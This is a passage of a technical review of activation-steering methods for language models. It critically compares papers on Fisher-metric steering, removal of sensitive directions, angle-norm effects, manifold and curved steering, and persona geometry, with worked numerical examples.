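| (1, 1) | (0.50, 0.50) | 12.6 | 0.71 | (0.01, 0.99) | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| (1, 0.1) | (0.99, 0.10) | 49.0 | 1.00 | (0.50, 5.00) | 25.0 | 5.02 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 50.0 | 1.00 | (1, 0) | 50.0 | 1.00 |

(Real steps would be much smaller, which divides all the costs by the same factor.)

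For q = (1, 1), both coordinates raise the score equally, but the first costs 100 times as much, so the corrected step hardly uses it. This reduces the cost by a factor of 25.5. For q = (1, 0), only the expensive coordinate affects the score, so there is nothing to correct. The saving therefore depends on how q is spread over G's eigenvectors as well as on how uneven G is. Wang and colleagues show that the ratio of the two costs is

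(qᵀGq)(qᵀG⁻¹q) / (qᵀq)²

The ratio is 1 if q is an eigenvector of G. It is at most (a + b)²/(4ab), where a and b are G's smallest and largest eigenvalues. That maximum is 25.5 here, and q = (1, 1) reaches it.

An ordinary steering vector, such as a difference of average activations, doesn't have to point along q. In this example, where q = (1, 1), steering along (0, 1) changes the output by 0.50, almost the minimum, while steering along (1, 0) changes it by 50. Wang and colleagues prove that any step with the right effect on the score changes the output by ½eᵀGe more than the optimal step does, where e is the difference between the two steps. An ordinary steering vector can therefore be good enough if its errors lie in directions that barely affect the output. Suppose we add a third coordinate that doesn't affect the score and has an entry of 0.0001 in G. Moving 10 units along it adds only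 0.005 to the output change, although the cosine between the new step and the optimal one is just 0.10.

### Cheap steps can be long

That last step is also ten times as long as the one with the smallest predicted change in output, but G gives the extra length little weight. In the table, the corrected step for q = (1, 0.1) halves the predicted change but is five times as long as the Euclidean step. Since G describes only small steps, a long step with a small predicted change may take the activation far from where the model normally operates.

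One possible reason steering fails, according to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), is that the later layers have to process activations unlike any that occurred in training. This risk applies to ordinary steering vectors as well as corrected steps. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) reports that ordinary steering vectors often need to be about as long as the activation itself, or longer. It uses a generative model of activations to move the steered activation back towards typical ones. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) instead keeps the activation's length fixed and requires a minimum cosine between the edit and the steering direction.

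Replacing G with G + αI also shortens the step. With q = (1, 1) and α set to the median eigenvalue, 50.5, the step becomes (0.25, 0.75). Its Euclidean length is 0.79, and half its squared length under G is 3.5. The step therefore stays closer to the starting point in Euclidean distance, but loses part of the reduction in length under G.

### Steering verb forms

Wang and colleagues tested FishBack on GPT-2 Small, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. The concepts were three changes to a verb, from "run" to "runs", to "running" and to "ran". They selected contexts by Park and colleagues' rule, so the verb pairs started with at least 70% of the probability.

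The researchers steered each context until the changed forms had 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pairs' total probability. FishBack moves in up to 30 small steps and updates the direction after each. When a method passed a target, they searched between the last two steps for the point that matched it exactly. They then rescaled the probabilities of the remaining tokens to add up to 1 and measured the KL divergence between the distributions before and after steering. The table shows the median ratio of each method's divergence to FishBack's, so values above 1 favour FishBack. For the two larger models, it covers only the early and middle layers.

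| Method | Source of the direction | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | Difference of average activations | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| ActAdd | Difference between two prompts | 6.52 | 3.50 | 2.93 |
| ITI | Probes | 2.01 | 3.08 | 3.61 |
| ReFT | Training | 2.67 | 2.20 | 1.93 |
| Representation Surgery | A fitted affine map | 1.97 | 2.75 | 2.11 |
| Euclidean version of FishBack | q alone | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |
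| Best of the first five in each case | | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.49 |

FishBack usually did better than the others but not always. It beat CAA in about 70% of cases in each model.

The Euclidean version is the most informative comparison because it follows the same procedure as FishBack and omits only the correction. The first five methods use a fixed direction, while FishBack adapts its direction to every context and updates it along the way, so comparing FishBack with them doesn't isolate the effect of the metric. FishBack produced about a quarter less off-target change than the Euclidean version in GPT-2 Small, and 44% and 59% less in the larger models.

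These ratios include only cases where both methods reached the target. In the early and middle layers of Llama-3-8B, FishBack reached at least 98% of targets and CAA about 60%, a practical advantage that the ratios leave out. In Qwen3-8B, however, the Euclidean version reached only 23–36% of targets, so the figure of 2.45 applies to a minority of cases.

The experiments also don't test the formula's exact direction. Wang and colleagues found that the regularised G⁻¹q sometimes made too little progress towards the target, so they fixed the cosine between the step and q at 0.3 in GPT-2 and 0.5 in the larger models, and used G⁻¹q only to choose the rest of the step. In GPT-2's third layer, this raised the cosine from a median of 0.13. But in the larger models the median was already between 0.68 and 0.87, so the rule turned the step further from q than the formula recommends. In the example with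 q = (1, 1), a cosine of 0.5 gives the step (−0.37, 1.37). The quantity being minimised is then 7.6, compared with 12.6 for the Euclidean step and a minimum of 0.50.

Another test supports using the Jacobian. Wang and colleagues applied H, the Fisher metric of the last layer, directly at earlier layers. This typically caused 1.4 to 2.7 times as much off-target change as the full pullback in GPT-2, and 1.4 to 3.6 times as much in Qwen3-8B. The results for Llama-3-8B were inconclusive. In both larger models, the direction based on H had a median cosine of at least 0.90 with q, so using H hardly corrected q.

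### Where the advantage disappears

FishBack had almost no reliable advantage in the deepest layers tested in the larger models, about three quarters of the way through the network. Only 1 of 18 comparisons there was statistically significant in Llama-3-8B and 2 of 18 in Qwen3-8B, compared with 10 and 18 respectively in the middle layers.

Wang and colleagues attribute this mainly to G becoming more even, which lowers the limit on possible savings. This explanation doesn't fit Llama-3-8B well, where the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue they kept fell only from about 4,000 at layer 16 to about 3,900 at layer 24. A ratio of 3,900 would still allow an almost 1,000-fold saving.

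The direction of q is a better explanation. In these layers, the solution to the formula was closer to q than in earlier layers, with median cosines of 0.82 and 0.87, so there was less to correct. The remaining gains also correlated with how strongly q pointed along directions the output is sensitive to, with rank correlations of 0.50 and 0.62. A plain steering vector may therefore be enough in the late layers of these two models. This doesn't hold for late layers in general, since all 18 comparisons in the last layer tested in GPT-2 significantly favoured FishBack.

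### What the verb experiments leave open

The experiments cover only three verb endings, which is weak evidence about concepts that affect whole texts, such as honesty or politeness. Wang and colleagues argue that testing more concepts would not strengthen their case, because they have proved that Euclidean steering never has smaller side effects than the optimal step for the same change in the concept. But the proof applies to very small steps that follow the exact formula, while the experiments use large changes and a modified direction.

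As with dual steering, the score favours the method, because it is closely related to the KL divergence that FishBack minimises. It also covers only tokens outside the verb pairs, so it would miss the change of verb if steering moved probability from "run" to "walks" as well as to "runs". Wang and colleagues say that tokens outside the pairs account for most of the off-target change when the pairs have little probability, but they selected contexts where the pairs have at least 70% of the probability.

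FishBack also takes much more compute than a fixed steering vector, which needs only a single addition. In the larger models, FishBack needs about 280 partial forward passes to find G's main directions for one context, then about two more for each of the 30 steps.

Two other studies address some of these limits. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, compared ½δᵀGδ with the measured KL divergence in 99 combinations of model, layer and prompt. The median ratio was 1.000 and the range was 0.95 to 1.22, so the formula is accurate for small steps. Picozzi also averaged G over a set of reference prompts to find updates that work on new prompts without repeating the calculation for each one. These updates changed the model's behaviour on the reference prompts less than Euclidean ones did. Across several uses of the metric, including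 steering and editing facts, the largest reduction in off-target change was two orders of magnitude.

In *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider effects beyond the next token, but they steer only at the last activation. For each position, they search for a separate steering vector that increases a reward, such as a score for correct code, minus a penalty based on the Fisher metric. Steering one token also affects later predictions by changing the text that follows. They prove that this indirect effect is negligible only for small vectors, in which case the gradient of the simple penalty approximates the gradient of the KL divergence for the whole text. The method achieved the highest average reward in six of seven combinations of model and task, which shows that the penalty is compatible with effective steering of longer texts.

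### Removing the most sensitive directions

Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, start from an ordinary CAA vector and remove the part that lies in the most sensitive directions. They compute the second derivative of a loss with respect to the steering vector. The loss is low when the model's first token fits the desired behaviour, such as "Great" for positive sentiment. The main part of this second derivative is again JᵀHJ, averaged over 12 prompts. They find its top 15 eigenvectors e₁, e₂, … and subtract the vector's components along them:

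v′ = v − (e₁ᵀv)e₁ − (e₂ᵀv)e₂ − …

This removes only 1–5% of the vector's squared Euclidean length, so its cosine with the original stays above 0.97. But even a small component can have a large effect. If the pullback metric weights the removed directions 100 times as heavily as the others, a component with 2.6% of the squared Euclidean length accounts for 73% of the squared pullback length. In Llama-3.1-8B, the removed component did have 2.6% of the squared Euclidean length, and removing it reduced the KL divergence from the unsteered model during text generation by a factor of three to four.

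In the earlier example, dividing by G nearly eliminates the first coordinate for q = (1, 1), and the subtraction eliminates it completely. Rescaled to have the same effect on the score, the step is (0, 1), which changes the output by 0.50, almost the minimum. But for q = (1, 0.1), the subtraction leaves only a small part of the useful direction. The rescaled step is (0, 10), which is twice as long as the optimal step and changes the output by 50, slightly more than the Euclidean step does.

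Azizi and colleagues saw a similar effect in one test. When they steered Llama to correct users' misconceptions, removing five directions worked best, and removing 25 was worse than removing none.

Experiments on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters covered sentiment, correcting misconceptions and refusing harmful requests. The cleaned vector did better than the original in all 25 combinations of model, task and layer. Without steering, Qwen2.5-7B refused 78% of harmful requests. The original vector was meant to raise this figure but lowered it to between 36% and 44%, while the cleaned vector raised it to between 88% and 98%. On misconceptions, the original vector made the models less honest, but cleaning it mostly just reduced the damage.

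The consistency across 25 tests is impressive, but the comparison uses the same strength α for both vectors. The cleaned vector is a gentler intervention at that strength, and the original might have done less harm at a lower α. FishBack's comparison at equal concept probability avoids this problem.

Azizi and colleagues also claim that steering along the sensitive directions reverses the intended behaviour. When they steered along these directions alone, the model favoured the wrong answer on 53–100% of inputs. But with random directions, it did so on 60–86% of inputs in most conditions, so the result is weak evidence of reversal.

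Whitening doesn't look like a substitute for this method. In the one condition tested, the 15 most sensitive directions overlapped with the 15 directions of greatest variance about as little as two random sets would.

Cleaning requires much less computation than FishBack, since it takes under two minutes per layer and adds none during generation. The share of a vector's squared length that lies in the sensitive directions may indicate when cleaning is unnecessary. For a refusal direction from earlier work, this share was about half that of the CAA vectors, and the direction achieved 100% refusal without correction.

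### Angle and length

Adding a vector to an activation changes the activation's direction and length. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separate the two effects. They write an activation as its length r times a unit vector u, and measure how strongly it expresses a concept by the cosine between u and the concept's direction s.

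Suppose an activation has length 1 and is perpendicular to s, and we want its cosine with s to be 0.7. Adding 0.98s achieves this and increases the length to 1.40. Rotating the activation towards s gives the same direction but keeps the length at 1, so everything in the activation other than the concept shrinks to 71% of its original size.

An activation's length carries almost no information about truthfulness, sentiment or toxicity. In seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, probes did about as well on activations rescaled to length 1 as on the originals. For one sentiment dataset in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the accuracies were 92.4% and 92.5%, compared with 53.4% for a probe that used only the length.

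To find out whether the length matters for steering, Aparin and Gaintseva rotated activations to a fixed cosine and then varied their length. They measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. The table gives it as a multiple of the unsteered model's, along with the improvement on the steering task in percentage points:

| Target cosine | Perplexity, same length | Perplexity, 20% longer | Task gain, same length | Task gain, 20% longer |
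|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | 3.5 | 4.8 |

They emphasise that a longer activation cuts perplexity by a factor of 1.8 at a cosine of 0.7. But perplexity is still over 80 times its normal value there, and the task gain is smaller than at a cosine of 0.3. At 0.3, where steering achieves most of its benefit and raises perplexity only moderately, lengthening the activation makes almost no difference.

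The evidence that activation length matters under strong steering is also less consistent than it seems. When each token had its own target cosine, addition preserved fluency much better than rotation, although the resulting activations differ only in length. But when one fixed vector was added to every token, restoring the original lengths afterwards made little difference. The first token might explain the discrepancy. Its activation is unusually long in Llama and Qwen models, so adding a fixed vector hardly changes its direction, whereas steering to a target cosine turns it as far as any other.

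For moderate steering, these results give little reason to replace plain addition with a method that preserves length. But steps that give the activation the same length and cosine with s can have different side effects, depending on what happens to the rest of the activation. Aparin and Gaintseva kept the length and cosine fixed and turned the rest of the activation by 0.2 radians, or about 11°. Perplexity rose 15–21% for random directions and 32–43% for directions in which activations vary a lot.

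## Steering along a fitted manifold, and whether outputs share its shape

Ordinary steering moves an activation in a straight line, so when a feature lies on a circle, the path cuts across the inside. On a weekday circle of radius 1, with Monday at 0° and Thursday at 154°, the midpoint of the straight path between them is 0.22 from the centre. That point doesn't encode any weekday. The nearest days, Tuesday and Wednesday, are 0.81 away, and the farthest, Saturday, is 1.22 away.

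What a model predicts at this midpoint depends on how its later layers read the activation. Suppose each day's score is ten times the inner product of the activation with that day's position, and all other tokens together have a fixed score of 4. Monday's own activation then gives Monday a probability of 95%. At the midpoint no day scores much above 2, so the other tokens win. The table compares this with a curve that runs around three circles at once, like the one in the section on character counts:

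| Halfway from Monday to Thursday | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday | Not a weekday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One circle, straight path | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.74 |
| One circle, along the curve | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Three circles, straight path | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Three circles, along the curve | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

With three circles, the straight path jumps from Monday to Thursday without ever making Tuesday or Wednesday likely. Both problems occur in Llama 3.1 8B. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* describes a straight path on which the predicted tokens aren't weekdays, and Wurgaft and colleagues call the jumps "teleportation".

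### Fitting one curve to activations and another to outputs

To find out whether following the curve avoids these problems, Wurgaft and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They did the same for months, letters of the alphabet and people's ages. The procedure has five steps:

1. Record the activation at layer 28 of 32, at the last token of the question, along with the model's prediction. The prediction has one probability for each day and one for all other tokens combined.
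2. Keep only the top 64 principal components of the activations.
3. Average the activations over all questions with the same answer, and average the predictions in the same way. For example, "two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday" both count towards Wednesday.
4. Fit a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces, through the average activations. The curve is closed for weekdays and months and open for letters and ages.
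5. Take the square roots of the average predictions and fit a second curve through them.

Taking square roots of the probabilities lets the researchers use Hellinger distance. It also puts every prediction on a sphere, because the squares of the coordinates add up to 1. A spline fitted directly to the averages would leave the sphere between them, so they fit it in a plane tangent to the sphere and then map it back.

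To steer from one value to another, they choose 50 points on a path between the two average activations. They insert each point into the model at layer 28 for 16 different questions, and average the resulting predictions. The straight path is (1 − t)h₀ + th₁. The curved path, which they call manifold steering, is

s((1 − t)u₀ + tu₁)

where s(u) is the point on the curve at coordinate u. If u counts days from Monday, halfway to Thursday is u = 1.5, which is between Tuesday and Wednesday.

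### Three metrics, three routes

Wurgaft and colleagues describe each way of steering as a geodesic under a different metric:

| Metric | Formula | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | I | straight line |
| Density-based | I / (αp(h) + β) | stays where natural activations are common |
| Pullback | JᵀHJ + εI | follows a short route through the outputs |

Here p(h) measures how common natural activations are near h, and α, β and ε are constants. In the pullback metric, H is a metric on outputs, as in the earlier sections.

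The density-based metric works like the bog in the first section. If p is 1 on the weekday circle and 0 away from it, then with α = 1 and β = 0.01 a step off the circle is about ten times as long as the same step on it. The distance from Monday to Thursday is then about 2.7 along the circle and up to 19.5 straight across. The constants matter because, by an ordinary ruler, the path along the circle is 1.38 times as long as the straight path. If steps off the circle counted only 1.2 times as much as steps on it, the straight path would still be shorter.

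At any one point, the density-based metric is a multiple of the identity matrix I, so it changes lengths but not angles, and the formula v = G⁻¹w still turns a probe's weights w into a step along w. This metric can help choose a long route, but it can't correct the direction of a small step as the pullback metric can. The language model experiments don't test it directly, because they follow the fitted spline without estimating the density p(h).

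### Distances along the two curves

The first test compares distances between values. Wurgaft and colleagues measured the distance between two values along the output curve, then correlated it with the distance along the activation curve and with the straight-line distance between activations:

| Task | Along the activation curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
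| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

They conclude that the two curves are approximately isometric, meaning that distances along one are proportional to distances along the other. This is a modest claim for curves, because distance along a curve doesn't depend on how it bends, so any two open curves of equal length are isometric. The test can only detect whether the values are spaced in similar proportions along both curves.

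High correlations are also easy to get when there are many values in a fixed order. Suppose each of the 90 steps from age 10 to age 100 had a random length between 0.5 and 1.5 on one curve and an unrelated random length in the same range on the other. Distances along the two curves would still typically have a correlation above 0.99, because 50 steps are longer than 5 steps on both. The correlation of 0.89 for the months is more informative, because it shows that the spacing differs noticeably.

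The comparison also puts straight lines at a disadvantage, because it measures output distance along a curve. Suppose the model gives the right age a probability of 80% and each neighbouring age 10%. The direct Hellinger distance between two predictions is then 0.66 for ages one year apart, 0.95 for two years and 1 for any larger gap, while distance along the output curve keeps growing. A researcher who wants to know how much two predictions differ needs the direct distance, which straight-line distance between activations might match better than the table suggests.

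Surfaces give a better test, because two surfaces can have different internal geometries. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned ordinary words to the points of a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model 2,048 words from a random walk between neighbouring points. The activations formed a dome-like surface. Distances along this surface correlated at 0.99 with distances along the output surface, compared with 0.90 for straight-line distances. On a 9 × 9 cylinder, the correlations were 0.99 and 0.81. Moving along one axis of the fitted surface changed the predicted position along that axis and hardly changed it along the other. Because the words were assigned to positions arbitrarily, the model must have learned this geometry from the prompt rather than from how the words occur in ordinary text.

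The curves have their largest advantage over straight lines in an experiment with a small video model of Mountain Car, a simulation in which a car has to build up speed to leave a valley. Distances along the two curves had a correlation of 0.996, compared with 0.06 for straight lines. But this is much weaker evidence, because the researchers calculated the "output", a set of probabilities for the car's position, from the activation's distances to points on the activation curve, which largely guarantees a close match. The predicted images don't have this problem. On the straight path the car became blurred and then jumped to its destination, while on the curved path it moved smoothly up the hill.

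### Steering along the curve

For the steering experiments, Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far each prediction p was from the nearest point q on the output curve, using

−log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

This is 0 when the two are identical. If the model naturally gives Monday 80% and its neighbours 10% each, a prediction split evenly between Monday and Thursday is 0.46 away from it. Adding up the distances for all 50 points gives what they call the energy of the path:

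| Task | Along the curve | Straight path | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 2.7 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 3.0 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 2.9 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 2.6 |

The straight path had on average 2.8 times the energy of the curved one. The ratio was similar across tasks, but the absolute values differed. The straight path averaged 0.019 per point on weekdays and 0.27 on ages. In the plots, probability moved from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday along the curve but jumped on the straight path. This fits Sarfati and colleagues' finding for means and spreads that following a curve also had fewer side effects.

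However, the two methods also differ in how much of the activation they replace. Manifold steering changes only the 64 principal components and keeps the rest of the question's own activation. Straight steering replaces the whole activation with a point between two averages, so it also erases the question's own activation outside those components. This erasure could account for some of the extra energy.

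Oozeer and colleagues repeated the comparison with both paths confined to the 64 components, and the difference nearly disappeared. On weekdays the energies were 0.1014 for the straight path and 0.1011 for the spline. The spline did slightly better on letters and slightly worse on months and ages. Neither path steered the model well, so this doesn't refute the original result. A weekday was the most likely token at only 4–5% of the points, and the intended day had a probability of 5% at the end of the path. The original experiment moved probability smoothly between days with the same kind of spline, so something else must differ between the two setups. It is unclear how much of the factor of 2.8 comes from the shape of the path.

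### From outputs back to activations

The reverse experiment starts from the output curve. Wurgaft and colleagues picked 20 predictions along it, for example from Thursday to Sunday, and searched for a path of activations that would produce them. The search started from a straight line and adjusted ten control points to reduce the Hellinger distance to the target predictions. They then measured how closely the result followed the activation curve, which the search had not used. An R² of 1 would be a perfect match:

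| Task | Path found from outputs | Straight path |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The search didn't have to move the path towards the activation curve, but it did so on every task. This is better evidence of a link than the correlations, though three choices made this result more likely. The search was limited to 32 principal components, which excluded most of the directions in which natural activations rarely vary. On every task except weekdays, it also had a penalty for activations of unusual length, to keep it out of a "high-norm shortcut basin". The need for this penalty implies that other activations can produce similar predictions. Finally, the R² ignores any movement of the path outside the few directions in which the activation curve extends.

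The choice of target matters even more. The search aimed for predictions on the output curve, which the researchers had fitted to natural predictions, rather than the shortest path between two predictions. Suppose again that the model gives the right day 80% and its neighbours 10% each. The shortest path from Monday's prediction to Thursday's has a Hellinger length of 1.11 and moves probability directly from Monday and its neighbours to Thursday and its neighbours. A path through the natural predictions for Tuesday and Wednesday is at least 2.06 long.

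So by the Fisher metric alone, teleportation is the shorter route. The preference for passing through Tuesday comes from restricting the path to natural predictions. Wurgaft and colleagues observed this in Mountain Car, where the activations they found left the activation curve when the target was the unrestricted shortest path. The activations returned to the curve as a penalty pushed the target towards natural outputs.

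### Does this amount to one shared geometry?

Wurgaft and colleagues describe the two curves as two images of the same conceptual geometry. Goodfire adds that the match is striking because the two shapes need not have aligned. The experiments do support a link between the curves, since values have the same order on both, and moving an activation along its curve moves the prediction roughly along the other. This is causal evidence for claim (a) from the first section, that the feature traces a curve the model uses.

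The alignment is less surprising at layer 28, though, because only a few layers are left before the output. By then the activation at the last token already encodes the answer, and the remaining layers mainly turn it into probabilities. A similar match in the middle of the network would be stronger evidence that the geometry guides the computation.

The results are weaker evidence for claim (b), that the surrounding space needs a non-Euclidean metric. Straight lines are the geodesics of every fixed inner product, including the whitened and causal ones, so the failure of the straight path isn't evidence for one of these over another. Nor does it require a metric that varies from place to place, since we can follow the curve and measure its length with the Euclidean metric.

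The researchers measured the curve's Euclidean length, which depends on the coordinates. If we stretch the second axis of the weekday circle by a factor of three, Monday to Tuesday becomes 2.39 along the curve and Tuesday to Wednesday becomes 1.19. The route depends less on the coordinates. With fixed values of u, stretching the average activations stretches the spline in exactly the same way, so it still passes through the days in order. The architecture rules out this kind of stretching in the residual stream of a model with RMSNorm, such as Llama. This makes the Euclidean length well defined, but it doesn't show that equal lengths mean equal changes in the feature.

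The pullback metric avoids the dependence on coordinates, but it gives most directions in the activation space almost no length. With seven days of the week and one probability for everything else, predictions can change in only seven independent ways. At least 4,089 of the 4,096 directions are therefore null, and only the term εI gives them any length. With ε = 0.001, the value Oozeer and colleagues use, moving ten units in a null direction adds only about 0.3 to the length of a path. The shortest path can therefore leave the region of natural activations if doing so shortens its route through the output space.

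In a pullback metric, a small eigenvalue makes a step in that direction short. Oozeer and colleagues get this backwards when they write that the metric penalizes leaving the manifold because directions off it have small eigenvalues. To keep a path among natural activations, we need a density-based term or an explicit restriction to the curve.

### Finding a route without labels

To fit a spline, researchers must know the answer to every question and whether the values form a loop or a line. Oozeer and colleagues tried to do without this information. They trained a small network φ so that, for activations h₁ and h₂ from two questions, the Euclidean distance between φ(h₁) and φ(h₂) matches the Hellinger distance between the model's predictions. They then use the pullback metric of φ, JᵀJ + εI, where J is the Jacobian of φ, in place of the language model's own pullback metric because it takes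 less compute. To find a geodesic, they start with points on a straight line and move them until the path stops getting shorter. The method needs a list of relevant tokens, such as the seven weekdays, but not their order or the answers to the questions.

They compared these learned routes with straight paths and splines on the same four tasks:

| | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
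| Energy, better of straight path and spline | 0.101 | 0.112 | 0.023 | 0.188 |
| Energy, learned route | 0.009 | 0.046 | 0.035 | 0.531 |
| Probability of the intended value at the end, straight path and spline | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| The same, learned route | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.79 |
| Values in between that became most likely, spline | 37% | 82% | 59% | 95% |
| The same, learned route | 63% | 50% | 28% | 14% |

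The learned route stayed closer to natural predictions on weekdays and months but strayed further from them on letters and ages. Oozeer and colleagues point out that a method can also have low energy because it barely steers, since an unsteered model makes natural predictions. This probably makes the straight path and the spline look better than they should on ages, where the learned route gave the intended age almost six times as much probability.

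The last two rows are consistent with the earlier calculation. A metric based only on outputs does not require a path to pass through the values in between, and with 91 ages the learned path skipped most of them.

The comparison has a serious flaw, which the researchers acknowledge: the learned route replaces all 4,096 entries of the activation, while the other two methods replace only the 64 principal components. When the researchers trained 22 versions of their network on the 64 components, none steered the model better than a straight line. The advantage could therefore come from replacing the whole activation rather than from the learned geometry. Testing a straight path through all 4,096 dimensions would settle this, but the researchers didn't do so.

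Another result makes this control more important. For weekdays, Oozeer and colleagues also computed the true pullback metric through the remaining layers of the language model. The route found with this metric differed from the one found with φ by an average of only 0.2% of the distance between their endpoints, and the two routes' energies were the same to four decimal places. They take this as proof that φ is a good substitute for the true metric. But both searches started from the same straight line, so the routes would also agree this closely if neither search had moved far from it.

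### Strengthening a trait

Steering from Monday to Thursday has a known destination. Researchers more often want to strengthen a trait, such as honesty, and there may be no natural activation that marks the end of the path. A curve fitted to known values can only extrapolate beyond the last one. A natural cubic spline, the kind used for letters and ages, extrapolates as a straight line, so following it past the last value is the same as ordinary steering.

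In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) try to steer along a curved path for this kind of task. They use kernel PCA, which adds products of the coordinates before finding the main directions of variation. With two coordinates x₁ and x₂, it also uses x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂². A straight line in this larger space generally corresponds to a curve in the original one. Their method maps an activation into the larger space, adds a multiple of the difference between the averages with and without the trait, and maps the result back approximately. It then restores the part of the activation that the mapping lost.

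They tested two models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. For the first four traits below, the numbers give the rise in the probability of choosing an answer that shows the trait, in percentage points. For the others, they give the rise in a score out of 100 from another language model:

| Trait | Llama, curved | Llama, straight | Phi, curved | Phi, straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
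| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Accepting correction | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

The curved method won seven of eight comparisons on multiple-choice questions, but only three of eight on open-ended text, where it lost four and tied one. Raval and colleagues describe the curved method as consistently better, which is too strong. The straight method did almost nothing on Phi's multiple-choice questions, although it worked well on Phi's open-ended text. The pushes may have been too weak for those questions, in which case the curved method's large gains there are weak evidence about the effect of curvature.

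One experiment meant to show that activation spaces are curved used a second network, trained to compress activations into a few coordinates and reconstruct them. The geodesic distance between two points, measured in the reconstructed activations, was divided by the straight-line distance between their compressed coordinates. A ratio other than 1 was interpreted as evidence against a linear geometry. But the scale of the compressed coordinates is arbitrary. If the network reconstructs activations as 3z from a single coordinate z, every ratio is 3 although the activations lie on a straight line. If it reconstructs them as (3z₁, z₂) from two coordinates, the ratios vary between 1 and 3 although the space is flat.

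Their test on artificial data is more convincing. They placed two classes on patches of spheres in 512 dimensions and varied the curvature. The two methods did about equally well on nearly flat patches, but on strongly curved ones the straight method pushed points far from the data, while the curved method kept them about three times closer. This shows that the curved method can help when a trait is curved, but not that traits in language models are curved enough for it to matter.

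### A test for when curvature matters

In *PersonaManifold*, Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) offer a way to check this in advance. They gave three models about 2,000 personas, such as "a conflict-averse pediatrician who prioritizes harmony", and averaged each persona's activations over 40 questions. They then linked each persona to its nearest neighbours and measured the shortest route through the links. Within each neighbourhood, a step counts as longer in directions where the personas vary less, as in whitening, but with a covariance matrix that changes from place to place.

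To test the distances, they took one persona, a second that behaves similarly and a third that behaves differently, and checked whether the similar one was closer. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time:

| Distance | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 62.1% | 61.5% | 60.8% |
| Whitened, with one fixed matrix | 64.3% | 63.9% | 63.0% |
| Based on routes through the data, without whitening | 65.8% | 65.1% | 64.3% |
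| Routes through the data with local whitening | 68.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |

The comparison separates uneven variance from curvature, which people often confuse. Both seem to matter, although the share due to curvature is uncertain. When Xu and colleagues turned off only the whitening in their method, the score for Llama fell from 65.8% to 63.8%. By that measure, following the data adds less than two points by itself.

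Their proposed test is the ratio of the geodesic distance to the Euclidean distance. In the quarter of pairs with the highest ratios, the geodesic distance improved accuracy by 11–12 points, compared with 1–1.5 points in the lowest quarter. They recommend curved steering when the ratio is above 1.2, as it is for about 60% of pairs. On the unit weekday circle, the ratio is 1.03 for adjacent days, 1.15 for days two apart and 1.38 for days three apart, so only three-day moves, such as Monday to Thursday, would pass the test.

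The idea is sensible, but the ratio depends on how much the personas vary in each direction as well as on curvature. Suppose they varied with a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.5 in another, on a perfectly flat surface. Whitening would double the length of steps in the second direction, so a route in that direction would have a ratio of 2. Using ordinary lengths for both the route and the straight line would avoid this, as in the weekday example.

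Xu and colleagues also steered between pairs of personas. For pairs with high ratios in Llama, they scored how consistent the model's replies were at points between the two personas. Straight paths scored 0.58, moving from one known persona to the next without smoothing scored 0.67, and their smooth curve scored 0.72. Most of the gain over straight paths therefore came from passing through known personas, and the rest came from smoothing. For pairs with low ratios, all the methods did about equally well.

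### Known values are the easy case

The weekday experiments have the same ambiguity. A path from Monday to Thursday made of straight lines through Tuesday and Wednesday would stay at least 0.90 from the centre of the unit circle, so it might work almost as well as the spline. If Gupta and colleagues are right that weekdays are seven separate states, the points between them have no natural meaning for a curve to capture.

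Images provide a clearer case. In *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026) studied concepts with natural intermediate states in FLUX.1, a family of text-to-image models. They prompted for five ordered levels of each concept, such as straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily hair, starting from the same random noise each time. The activations for the middle levels lay off the straight line between those for the two end levels, which is why the researchers say a concept can be "linearly identifiable" without being "linearly traversable".

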